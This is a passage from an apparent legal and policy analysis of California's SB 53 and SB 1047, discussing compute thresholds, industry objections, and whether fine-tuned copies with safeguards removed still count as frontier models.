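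SB 53 did much less about Newsom's main objection. It dropped the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, but it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Because it covers only foundation models, it also excludes specialised models of any size, such as a larger version of the drug-design system from 2022. The Legislature acknowledged part of the problem, finding that smaller companies' foundation models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

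The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations made the same objection to SB 53 in September 2025 and said it was consistent with their position on SB 1047. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build powerful models. They also asked the Legislature to state that a developer's obligations do not cover models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified.

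The definition in the 2025 law has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative", so it also lacks the $10 million condition for fine-tuned copies. If a third party spends $2,000 on removing the safeguards from a published frontier model, the altered copy is still a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The better reading is that it remains a frontier model and that its help with a weapon can count under the definition.
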